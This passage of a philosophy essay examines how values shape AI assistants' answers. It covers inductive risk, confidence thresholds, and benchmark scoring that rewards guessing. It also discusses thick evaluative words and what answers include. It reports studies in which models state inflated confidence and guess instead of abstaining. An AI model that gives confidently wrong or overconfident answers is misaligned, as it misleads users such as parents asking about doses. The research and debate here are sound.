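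Betz takes his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest, scientists barely understand the processes at work, and Betz says they may simply report this. In the middle states, they can give the direction of a change, its order of magnitude or a range. They can give a full probability distribution only in the best state.

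Douglas had anticipated this defence. She pointed out that a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, and that deciding the inaccuracy doesn't matter is "always a moral judgment". Betz replied that her argument works only if every hedged claim carries a substantial risk of error, which he considered plainly false. He seems to be right, since an assistant that says "I don't know the right dose" is very unlikely to be mistaken.

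It is harder to say which hedged claim the assistant should choose. The same evidence might put several beyond reasonable doubt: that five millilitres is a possible dose, that the dose is between two and ten millilitres, and that it depends on the child's weight. A parent might act differently on each. Epistemic values favour the most informative claim that is still beyond reasonable doubt, but they don't determine how much doubt is reasonable. Betz answers this by pointing to the facts people already treat as settled when they make decisions. That standard is a convention, and like the 5% significance level, it may reflect the values of whoever established it.

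Stephen John's reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC must "translate" claims. Betz concedes that if value-free advice turned out to be harmful, that would be a reason not to give it, whatever the merits of the argument from inductive risk.

### Turning a belief into a report

Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revived Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientists have to communicate. An adviser must often express her beliefs on a standard scale, which may be coarser than the beliefs themselves. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, for example, which the website Understanding Uncertainty reproduces, "virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90%, and "likely" above 66%.

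Suppose a scientist puts the probability of a flood between 85% and 95%. "Very likely" may overstate the danger and "likely" may understate it. Her evidence doesn't settle which term to use, so she has a reason to consider which mistake would do more harm. If she could use a finer scale and say "between 85% and 95%", her values would have little effect on her answer. Steele's argument is therefore stronger against verbal scales than against numerical ones, at least when the scientist can give numbers and her audience can use them.

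Values may also affect a probability before anyone reports it. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, point out that a scientific model is adequate or inadequate for some purpose, rather than true or false. When climate modellers set the numbers that govern cloud formation, they choose the ones that best compensate for energy that the models wrongly lose at the top of the atmosphere, rather than the ones that best describe clouds. Modellers who prioritize predicting different variables may adjust the same model differently and get different results. Winsberg adds that which research society funds also affects probabilities. In 1925, a decision to fund research on smoking and cancer would very likely have changed the probability that scientists gave to a link between them, though nobody could have known in which direction.

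Language models depend on similar choices. A developer that collects more medical text, or pays more doctors to check answers, will probably get a model with a better estimate of the dose. Values are then among the causes of the estimate but do not justify it. Nearly everything is "value-laden" in this sense. The cloud example is more serious because the modellers' purpose is their reason for choosing one number over another.

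Harvard and Winsberg also argue that reporting probabilities would save the value-free ideal only if there were a single correct way to get from evidence to a probability and the scientist applied it perfectly. Many philosophers instead regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief. On that view, a scientist cannot be wrong about her probability in the way she can be wrong about a fact, but reporting it is still an action, and she may choose what to report based on its likely effects. A doctor who is 80% sure that a drug will work might say "90%" so that the patient takes it. An honest doctor would say 80%, so the example does not show that every reported probability reflects the reporter's aims.

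### An ideal reasoner

Most of these rejoinders depend on human limits, such as coarse scales and imperfect models. But Rudner claimed that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgments. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, tests this claim by imagining an agent that knows all the available evidence perfectly, follows rules without bias, and puts the advancement of science ahead of other aims. The agent is Bayesian, meaning it assigns probabilities to its beliefs and chooses the option with the best expected results.

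Dressel's agent reports probabilities and also makes decisions, such as whether to use a certain model in a study, so it needs a threshold. Dressel gives the scientific results of each decision a weight of T and its effects on the rest of the world a weight of 1 − T. If T is 1, the agent ignores all effects outside science.

Suppose that within science an error is exactly as bad as a true result is good, while outside science it is 19 times as bad. With T at 1, the agent acts when it is more than 50% sure. With T at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 74%, and with T at 0 it is 95%. Even a small concern for the outside world raises the threshold considerably, but nothing forces the agent to have any, so Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not compel a perfect scientist to use non-epistemic values.

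One objection is that setting T to 1 is itself a value judgment, because it treats the effects on other people as unimportant. Dressel answers that the agent only assumes it may ignore those effects, which the value-free ideal permits. He compares the agent to a funding agency, which may ignore the damage a rejection does to an applicant's career but may not set out to cause it.

This comparison is less convincing for an assistant that parents consult about medicines. Its developer offers it as a source of help, so ignoring what a wrong dose would do looks more like negligence than like the agency's impartiality. Dressel himself thinks the perfect scientist should sometimes use non-epistemic values, even though it could avoid them, so his argument gives a developer no reason to avoid them. The idealisation doesn't fit an assistant anyway, because a language model has an imperfect grasp of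 the evidence, its training can bias it, and its developer usually cares more about making it useful than about advancing science.

### Hedging in a chat

A climate assessment can devote a paragraph to the uncertainty of each finding, but a parent with a crying child wants a few lines. Suppose the assistant's answer about the painkiller contains twenty claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. If the assistant attached a probability to every claim, the answer would be tiresome to read and the parent could easily miss the doubt about the dose. If it only put a general warning at the end, the parent would not know which claim to check.

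It makes sense to mention the doubt about the dose and leave out the doubt about, say, the year the drug went on sale, because a wrong dose could hurt the child and a wrong year could not. So the assistant still needs a threshold that depends on how harmful an error would be, but it now uses that threshold to decide which doubts to mention.

Readers also differ widely in the probability they attach to a word like "likely", and they tend to assume that everyone else understands it as they do. If some parents read "it's probably five millilitres" as a plain instruction, the hedge does little to protect their children. A developer who knows this has to decide how far to write for the least careful readers, since doing so makes answers longer and more alarming for the rest.

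Numbers are clearer than words, but they help only if they are roughly right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to state their confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of academic fields. GPT-4.1-mini gave an average confidence of 91%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 89% and 50 points. A parent who believed such a number would have been better off without it, though newer models may do better, and these models might do better on easier questions.

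An assistant that can't give a good probability can decline to answer. An overview article, also called *Inductive Risk*, notes that on one reading, the argument from inductive risk is a problem for the value-free ideal mainly where withholding judgment is undesirable. A historian can often wait for more evidence without much harm, but the parent of a child in pain cannot.

### How grading rewards guessing

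A language model acquires a general disposition to guess or abstain during training, rather than having its threshold set for each question. Developers choose between training methods partly by how well the resulting models score on standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that these scores encourage models to make things up. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns as little as a wrong answer. A model therefore scores best on average by always guessing, as a student does in an exam that doesn't penalise mistakes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave very little.

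The researchers illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. GPT-5-mini does not seem to be worse at recalling facts, because when the researchers told both models always to guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

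As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The question gives a confidence target t, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right is greater than t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. In the assertion threshold, c/(b + c), b is therefore 1 and c is t/(1 − t), so b + c is 1/(1 − t) and the threshold is t.

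For a target of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under plain accuracy grading, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. With the penalty, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 9 for 0.9, and 19 for the painkiller's threshold of 0.95.

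Test designers can write the same rule in other ways. In their own experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same outcomes. With a target of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. These versions differ only in scale and starting point, so the model's best choice is the same in each.

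### What penalties do to the rankings

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They scored the answers with no penalty and with a penalty of 1, then repeated the test with the penalty stated in the question.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
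| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without a penalty for errors, Claude Opus 4.5 comes last by a wide margin. With an unstated penalty of 1 point per error, it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it made fewer errors. These scores imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of the questions and Claude on about 30%. GPT-5 therefore ranks higher if the penalty is below roughly 0.9 points, and Claude ranks higher if it is above that. The researchers warn that this was not a controlled comparison, and stronger models have come out since. But the example shows that which model is better at answering factual questions can depend on how bad one considers errors to be.

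The choice of penalty can also decide which safety methods a company adopts. In one simple method, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score under the unstated penalty from 0.43 to 0.52 but lowered its plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

With heavier penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the question, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Some developers have begun to count errors in their own tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that this score rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, which is better than rewarding every guess but isn't appropriate everywhere.

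### Whether models respond to the stakes

A stated penalty is useful only if models act on it. In the SimpleQA experiment, the four models abstained more as the target rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Wang and colleagues found almost no response when they told ten models that each error would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points, using questions from three benchmarks. Even when the penalty made abstaining the best choice for most of the hard questions, the models still answered nearly all of them. Adding an instruction to use their own confidence when deciding made little difference.

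The models' stated confidence still contained some useful information. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to it themselves, every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam improved. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where never answering scores 0. But no model scored above 0, because their stated confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers still passed the threshold.

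*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the wording of a request can affect abstention far more than the stakes do. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models from different stages of post-training. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Someone who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were trying to avoid a serious error.

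The models' inability to tell which of their answers are correct does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it, and their decisions still barely changed with the target. These models are far smaller than the ones most people use, so the result may not hold for leading assistants.

A model can also have a threshold that nobody stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Probably nobody at Google chose that threshold, but if the model's confidence were accurate, it would be right for someone who considered a wrong answer about 0.6 times as bad as a right answer is good.

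Developers can deliberately choose how heavily to penalize a model for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error. Different penalties produced more or less cautious models. Models trained for a single penalty did better than one model that had to adjust to whichever penalty the prompt stated, so a developer using this method has a practical reason to set the penalty before training. The paper recommends choosing it by looking at error rates, abstention rates and the rewards of the intended use. Error and abstention rates can be measured, but somebody has to judge how much a mistake matters in that use.

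### Who chooses the penalty

Every penalty for a wrong answer implies a confidence threshold for answering, so anyone who chooses a grading scheme also chooses how to weigh errors against non-answers, even if they don't think about it. Plain accuracy grading sets the penalty at zero. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as Kalai and colleagues note, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking rules out a penalty of zero but allows both 0.1 and 100, which correspond to thresholds of about 9% and 99%.

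In a trivia test, the penalty might express only an epistemic preference about how to balance finding truths against avoiding errors, as Levi would say. This is harder to maintain once the model is used outside the test. If training on trivia makes a model more likely to guess in general, a penalty that suited trivia will affect what the model tells the parent. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point when they say that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

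A stated penalty arguably hands the choice to the user. If a user writes "answer only if you are at least 95% sure" and the assistant complies, the user has decided how to weigh a wrong answer against no answer. If the value-free ideal is read as excluding only the speaker's personal values, the assistant's answer could be neutral even though its threshold depends on how bad an error would be.

But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a developer still has to provide a default. A parent is more likely to write "it's for my four-year-old" than "t = 0.95". The assistant can infer from this what is at stake, but it still has to turn that into a threshold, and its training determines how. The person who sets the threshold also may not be the one harmed by a mistake. If a parent asks for a dose and says that a 10% chance of being right is good enough, the developer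 has to decide whether the assistant should accept that threshold on the child's behalf.

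## Evaluative words in factual answers

An assistant can get its facts right and still express a value judgment through its choice of words. Suppose a student asks what the heroines of Victorian novels have in common. The assistant could reply that most of them are chaste, or that most of them do not have sex before marriage. The two replies give much the same information, but "chaste" normally expresses approval as well. Adding "probably" would make the claim less certain but would not remove the approval, because that comes from the word "chaste".

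### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "rude", "cruel" and "courageous" do. Thin concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", evaluate while describing little or nothing. Calling something Max did "bad" conveys almost nothing about what he did, while calling it "selfish" conveys that he put himself ahead of other people.

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought such concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether a plan is treacherous depends on facts, such as whom it would betray, and if it is treacherous, that is usually a reason not to carry it out.

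In 1958 Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against a sharp line between facts and values. Many philosophers, following Hume, hold that no purely descriptive statement implies an evaluation. "Rude" expresses disapproval, much as "bad" does, but Foot argued that anyone who agrees that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it was rude. If she is right, the facts about the remark imply an evaluation of it, and an assistant could not avoid evaluating simply by keeping to the facts.

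R. M. Hare objected that Foot's reasoning would commit people to values they reject. His own example was an ethnic slur, but "lewd" works as well. By Foot's reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd, and whatever is lewd is bad in some way. Yet someone can consistently agree that a carnival dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. Foot could reply that the dance is lewd whether or not people are willing to call it that, just as a prune is still a prune when someone who dislikes the word insists on saying "dried plum". Whether the dance would then have to be bad depends on whether disapproval is part of the meaning of "lewd", which philosophers still dispute.

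### Separating the description from the evaluation

Hare thought a speaker can keep a word's description and drop its evaluation, for instance by putting "rude" in scare quotes or saying it in a certain tone of voice. He also observed that the descriptive part of a thick word is more stable than the evaluative part. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, people would understand Scrooge if he used "generous" as a criticism, but not if he used it to describe selfish acts.

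Simon Blackburn argued that to criticise a word, people need to separate what it describes from the attitude it expresses. In his view, men who call grown women "cute" are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To say that this response is misplaced, one has to be able to recognise the appearance without admiring it.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that this kind of separation is impossible. Suppose an outsider cannot even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind "chaste". If the word were a description with approval attached, and the description settled whom the word fits, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the approval, and predict whether the community would apply the word to a widow who remarries within a month or a wife who dances with strangers. McDowell thought that no such outsider could do this, and concluded that no purely descriptive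 phrase covers exactly the same cases as the word.

The word "kind" partly supports his view. It can be kind to shovel a neighbour's snow, adopt a stray cat, stand up to a friend's bully, tell the truth or tell a white lie. It is hard to see what these acts share apart from being kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they all benefit other people for those people's sake, and that one could define "benefit" descriptively as an increase in happiness. This definition covers the examples, but people who think that some pleasures are bad for us will reject it, and their objection is itself an evaluation.

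A language model can apply "chaste" sensibly to new cases, though it is doubtful that it has any outlook on sex. This does not make it a counterexample to McDowell, because it learned the word from people who did have such an outlook, in passages full of words like "pure" and "shameful". Its success therefore does not show that anyone could write down a purely descriptive rule for using the word.

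Hilary Putnam also rejected the separation of fact and value, arguing in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the two are entangled in words like "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was exceptionally cruel describes and condemns him, and may cite that cruelty to explain a rebellion. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare the relation between "brutal" and "bad" to the one between "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can produce the concept "red" by adding something to "coloured".

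Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, defended separation while accepting that McDowell's outsider would fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their analysis, an act is courageous if the person accepts harm, or a risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and the act is good for that reason. The outsider can understand all of this and still not know which acts qualify, because they do not know what the community counts as a greater good. Elstein and Hurka analyse "just" a little differently. Calling a distribution just means that it is good because of certain features, but the meaning of the word does not specify which ones. Two people can therefore both understand "just" and disagree about whether equal shares are just.

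If Hare is right, an assistant could in principle replace any thick word with a neutral phrase that fits exactly the same cases. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, it can isolate the descriptive part of the word's meaning, but that part fits too many cases. For "courageous", the phrase "accepted a risk of harm for the sake of a goal" fits both a firefighter and a burglar, and the assistant has to judge their goals to exclude the burglar. If McDowell and Putnam are right, there may be no neutral substitute. The disagreement matters less for particular acts than for generalisations. Nobody in this dispute denies that an assistant can report that a soldier ran through gunfire to reach a wounded man, but it is much harder to say neutrally that courageous soldiers make better officers.

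### Linguistic tests

Pekka Väyrynen (2013) holds a third position, that people convey an evaluation when they use a thick word, although the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning. They convey it because everyone knows that speakers who say "chaste" mostly approve of chastity. The evaluation normally stays in the background of a conversation, but it can become the main issue if someone challenges it. Philosophers test such proposals by checking which sentences sound wrong to competent speakers. The examples here come mainly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

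| Test | Example | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "That was cruel and not bad in any way." | Sounds contradictory | The evaluation is part of the meaning |
| Embedding | "Is Isolde chaste?" or "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan." | Still conveys approval of chastity | The evaluation is in the background |
| Refusal | "Isolde isn't chaste." | People who reject the ideal avoid this as well as "Isolde is chaste" | They object to the word, whether or not it applies |
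| Suspension | "The carnival wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year." | Acceptable to many speakers | The evaluation is not part of the meaning |
| Cancellation | "Taking the last piece is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad." | Sounds odd | The evaluation is more than a passing hint |

The embedding test works because a sentence normally stops asserting its content when it is put in a question or conditional. Someone who asks "Is Isolde tall?" has not claimed that she is tall. If "Isolde is chaste" asserted that her restraint is good, "Is Isolde chaste?" should not make that claim, but people who object to chastity as an ideal are still reluctant to ask the question. The cancellation test compares thick words with ordinary hints. A person who answers an invitation with "I have to work" hints that they are not coming, but can add "though I'll be there anyway" without sounding odd.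 Speakers cannot take back the criticism in "selfish" so easily. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter confirmed this in a 2021 survey, and found that the praise in words like "friendly" is easier to take back than the criticism in words like "rude".

Brent Kyle, who thinks the evaluation is part of the meaning, has replies to the results that favour Väyrynen. "Isolde isn't chaste" suggests she is unchaste, much as "he isn't happy" suggests he is unhappy, and people who reject the ideal don't want to suggest that. The question and the conditional both treat it as possible that someone is chaste, but if being chaste includes being good for one's restraint, people who see nothing good in the restraint will think nobody is. Kyle's explanation works, but he needs different accounts for different sentences, while Väyrynen needs only one. The suspension test is harder for Kyle to explain, though speakers'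 intuitions are also least firm on that test. On balance, the evidence slightly favours Väyrynen for words like "chaste" and "lewd", whose values many people reject. It is weaker for "cruel", since hardly anyone rejects the disapproval of cruelty.

On Väyrynen's view, whether a reply is neutral depends on who reads it and in what setting. The word "chaste" might be purely descriptive in a seminar on medieval ideals but moralising in a reply to a teenager. An assistant often knows too little about its readers to tell which it will be. The tests also show problems with two possible remedies, whichever theory is right. Adding "I don't mean this as a criticism" after a word like "selfish" will sound odd and may not work. Asking a question doesn't avoid evaluation either, since "Are you trying to be less selfish?" also conveys the criticism.

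### Mixed claims

Evaluative words also appear in the findings that assistants report. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it concerns a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, whether moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for the person concerned). One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, some by people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole, and others by how well people function, including their relationships and sense of meaning. Choosing among these measures involves a judgment about what it is for a life to go well. A researcher who uses their field's standard questionnaire relies on the judgment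 of the people who founded the research programme.

Suppose a survey found that new parents have fewer pleasant hours than before but find their lives more meaningful. An assistant asked whether having children increases well-being could then answer "no" or "yes" based on the same data. A larger survey would not help, because the data are not in doubt. Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from the problem of inductive risk. Even if scientists could decide how much evidence is enough without considering the consequences of errors, a claim about well-being would still presuppose a view of what well-being is.

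An assistant could avoid the problem by naming the measure, as in "people with longer commutes report less satisfaction with their lives". This is close to pure description, but the user no longer learns whether commuting is bad for them. Alexandrova thinks science should keep its mixed claims and follow three rules: bring the value judgments into the open, check whether the finding holds despite disagreement about them, and consult the people concerned. For example, if long commutes went with worse scores on all three kinds of measure, an assistant could report lower well-being without favouring any of them. She adds in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, on The Brains Blog, that the legitimacy of this science does not depend on getting well-being "right".

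An assistant can consult at least one of the people concerned, the user. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that discusses health with a user and establishes that by "health" the user means "vitality and joy", not the longest possible life. Advice that serves one aim could easily fail to serve the other.

### Rewriting a diabetes answer

Suppose someone writes that their fasting blood sugar is 104 milligrams per decilitre and asks what this means. The left column gives an ordinary reply, and the right column gives the same reply without the words "normal", "risk" or "healthy".

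| Ordinary reply | Rewritten reply |
|---|---|
| A normal reading is below 100, so yours is slightly high. | Your reading is 104. The American Diabetes Association puts readings below 100 in one category and readings from 100 to 125 in another. |
| This means you have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes. | People with readings from 100 to 125 develop type 2 diabetes more often than people with lower readings. |
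| A healthy diet and more exercise can help. | In trials, people with similar readings who exercised more and lost weight developed type 2 diabetes less often. |

A reader can't tell from the rewritten first line whether to be concerned. "Normal" sometimes just means "common", but in medicine it usually implies that readings in the range are better for people than readings outside it. Adding how many adults have readings below 100 would not convey this. In a country where most adults had readings above 100, a reading of 104 would be common, but a doctor might still say that it was not normal.

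The second line loses little, so it is the kind of case that fits Hare's view. People talk about the risk of getting diabetes but not about the risk of winning a prize, because "risk" implies that the outcome is bad. This is one of the reasons the philosopher Niklas Möller has given for calling "risk" and "safety" thick concepts. The rewritten line keeps the comparison between the two groups and drops the implication that diabetes is bad, which nearly every reader will supply for themselves.

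"Healthy" is the hardest word to replace. The World Health Organization defined health in the 1940s as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", which makes it at least as evaluative as well-being. The rewritten line covers only the effect on diabetes, whereas a healthy diet has to be good for a person overall. A diet could lower someone's blood sugar and still leave them weak or miserable. Listing more effects would help, but someone would have to decide how much each one matters before calling the diet healthy. Elstein and Hurka think "just" implies that something is good because of certain features, without specifying which, and "healthy" seems to work the same way.

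### Rewriting a code review

Suppose a programmer asks for a review of code that looks up a customer's orders in a database and returns their average price.

| Ordinary review | Rewritten review |
|---|---|
| There is a bug when a customer has no orders. | When a customer has no orders, the code divides by zero and the program stops. |
| The database query is safe. | The query treats whatever the customer types as data, so the customer cannot use it to send commands to the database. |
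| Otherwise, the code is clean. | Otherwise, no function is longer than twenty lines, no block of code appears twice, and the code uses every variable that it defines. |

A bug is behaviour that somebody does not want. Anyone can run the code and confirm that it divides by zero, but whether this is a bug depends on what the code is for. An accountant might prefer the program to stop rather than risk a misleading average of zero in a financial report. The rewritten line lets the programmer decide whether the behaviour is a bug. It also gives more detail than the original, so an experienced programmer may well prefer it, but a beginner may not realise that anything needs fixing.

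The rewritten second line describes protection against one kind of attack. "Safe" covers every danger worth worrying about, so the assistant has to judge which dangers those are and how much protection is enough. A list of attacks that the query resists, however long, doesn't imply that it is safe unless someone also judges the remaining attacks too unlikely or too harmless to matter. The rewritten line reassures the programmer less, but an assistant that had checked for only one kind of attack had no grounds for the extra reassurance.

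"Clean" comes closest to McDowell's description of "chaste". A programmer could satisfy all three conditions in the rewritten line and still produce code that nobody can follow. Someone who had never maintained another person's code could count lines and look for repetition, but would probably struggle to predict which code experienced programmers would call clean. Experienced programmers also disagree, for instance about whether ten tiny functions are cleaner than one long one. The values involved are practical, such as saving colleagues time, so this evaluation is much less likely to cause offence than the one in "chaste". But it is still an evaluation, and many people would expect an exchange like this to contain none.

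### When a standard fixes the word

A doctor or an engineer might object that these are technical terms. A laboratory that prints "normal" beside every reading below 100 is following a rule, and nobody there has to judge what is good for the patient. Ernest Nagel used a similar point in 1961 to defend value-free social science. As Alexandrova explains, he distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether a thing meets it, from estimating, which means judging only how far the thing has the features the ideal calls for. His example was anaemia, which a technician can detect from a blood count without having a view on whether it is bad.

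This is a strong objection, and convention can remove the evaluation from even a thin evaluative word like "good". Hare noticed that manuals on sewage disposal use "good effluent" as a technical description, so an engineer who calls effluent good means that it meets the specification. If a nurse asks whether 104 is normal by the American Diabetes Association's criteria, an assistant that answers "no" is only estimating whether the number meets those criteria. The content of the answer is descriptive, even though values may have justified the criteria.

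Most people who ask about a blood test do not name a standard, though, and the standards differ. The World Health Organization does not count fasting blood sugar as raised until it reaches 110, so a reading of 104 is slightly high by one standard and normal by the other. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people have readings between 100 and 109, and that 60 of them will develop diabetes within ten years. The lower limit would give those 60 a useful warning but falsely alarm the other 940, while the higher limit would alert none of them. Whatever the real numbers are, somebody has to decide how many false alarms a useful warning is worth. An assistant that just says "normal" or "slightly high" has adopted one organisation's decision, probably without the user realising that there was one. It could instead say which standard it is using and that the other sets a different limit.

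No standard for "clean" has this kind of authority. Many companies have style rules, and a program can check whether code follows them. But a programmer can sensibly complain that the company's rules make its code less clean, which would be a contradiction if "clean" just meant "follows the rules".

A standard also settles the meaning only for people who know about it. A swimmer who asks whether the effluent flowing into a river is good wants to know whether to get in the water. If the assistant replies "yes" because the effluent meets the engineers' specification, the swimmer will take the answer as a recommendation. This case fits Väyrynen's view well, since the same sentence is a description for one reader and an evaluation for another.

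### "Intelligence" and the names of benchmarks

Developers also use words like these for their own tests. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that "intelligence" is a thick concept, because it praises people while purporting to describe their abilities. Experts disagree about which abilities it covers, and so do different cultures. The paper argues that they disagree because people's values help determine which abilities they count, and that the same is true of machine learning benchmarks.

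Some psychologists have tried to turn "intelligence" into a technical term. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed studying Spearman's *g* instead, a statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how to divide them up. It is also somewhat uncertain whether different sets of tasks yield the same *g*. Researchers often validate a test by checking whether it predicts success in things that people consider important, such as school or work, and choosing those things reintroduces values.

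Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, involve similar choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a relative. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test for a related idea, "artificial capable intelligence", that requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test was whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Meredith Morris and colleagues left out physical tasks like Wozniak's and insisted on including abilities that matter for reasons other than economic ones, though their aim, a common language for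 comparing systems, sounds neutral. A system could reach AGI on one of these definitions and fall well short of it on another, even if everyone agreed about what the system can do.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that value-neutral benchmarks are impossible. Their argument combines two kinds of influence that Alexandrova would keep apart. Testing a model on medicine because medicine matters is like choosing a research topic, which even defenders of the value-free ideal allow values to guide. The score can still be a plain fact, because the share of questions a model answered correctly doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the questions. Reporting that score as a measure of intelligence, reasoning or safety is evaluative, because the result then counts as praise for the model. A benchmark's name alone can have this effect. "Humanity's Last Exam" suggests that a model that passes has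 nothing left to prove, while a description such as "hard questions from dozens of academic fields" does not.

An assistant asked which of two models is more intelligent is in the same position as one asked whether some code is clean. It can list the tasks and scores and let the user decide which tasks matter. If it names a winner, it has made that decision for the user, even if every score it relied on is correct.

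## What an answer includes, omits and takes as the default

Suppose someone asks an assistant what causes type 2 diabetes. One reply could name excess weight, too little exercise and a diet high in sugar. Another could name cheap sugary food, desk jobs and neighbourhoods with nowhere safe to walk. All of these contribute to the disease, and neither list needs a value-laden word such as "healthy". But the first draws attention to readers' own habits, and the second to what employers and governments could do. An assistant that stated only well-supported facts in plain words would still have to choose which facts to include and which to put first.

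### Significant truths

Scientists face the same choice. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science aims at significant truths rather than all truths, because there are endless truths that nobody has any reason to want. Which truths are significant depends partly on people's practical needs and curiosity. Kitcher compared theories to maps. A walker's map of London and a map of its underground railway can both be accurate while showing very different things, and neither is an incomplete version of a perfect map that shows everything. Longino similarly holds that a research community's aims help determine which features of a thing it sets out to describe.

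Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995) that an account can be entirely true and still be biased because it leaves out truths that matter to the question. This applies to the diabetes lists, since a reader who sees only one will probably assume that the causes on the other are minor.

An assistant can't avoid the problem by naming the biggest causes first, because how big a cause is depends on the comparison. Among people who all eat the same diet, diet explains none of the difference between those who get diabetes and those who don't, while genes may explain a lot of it. But the genes of a country's population hardly change in fifty years, so most of the rise in diabetes over that time must have other causes. Someone has to choose the comparison, and the choice depends on what they want to know.

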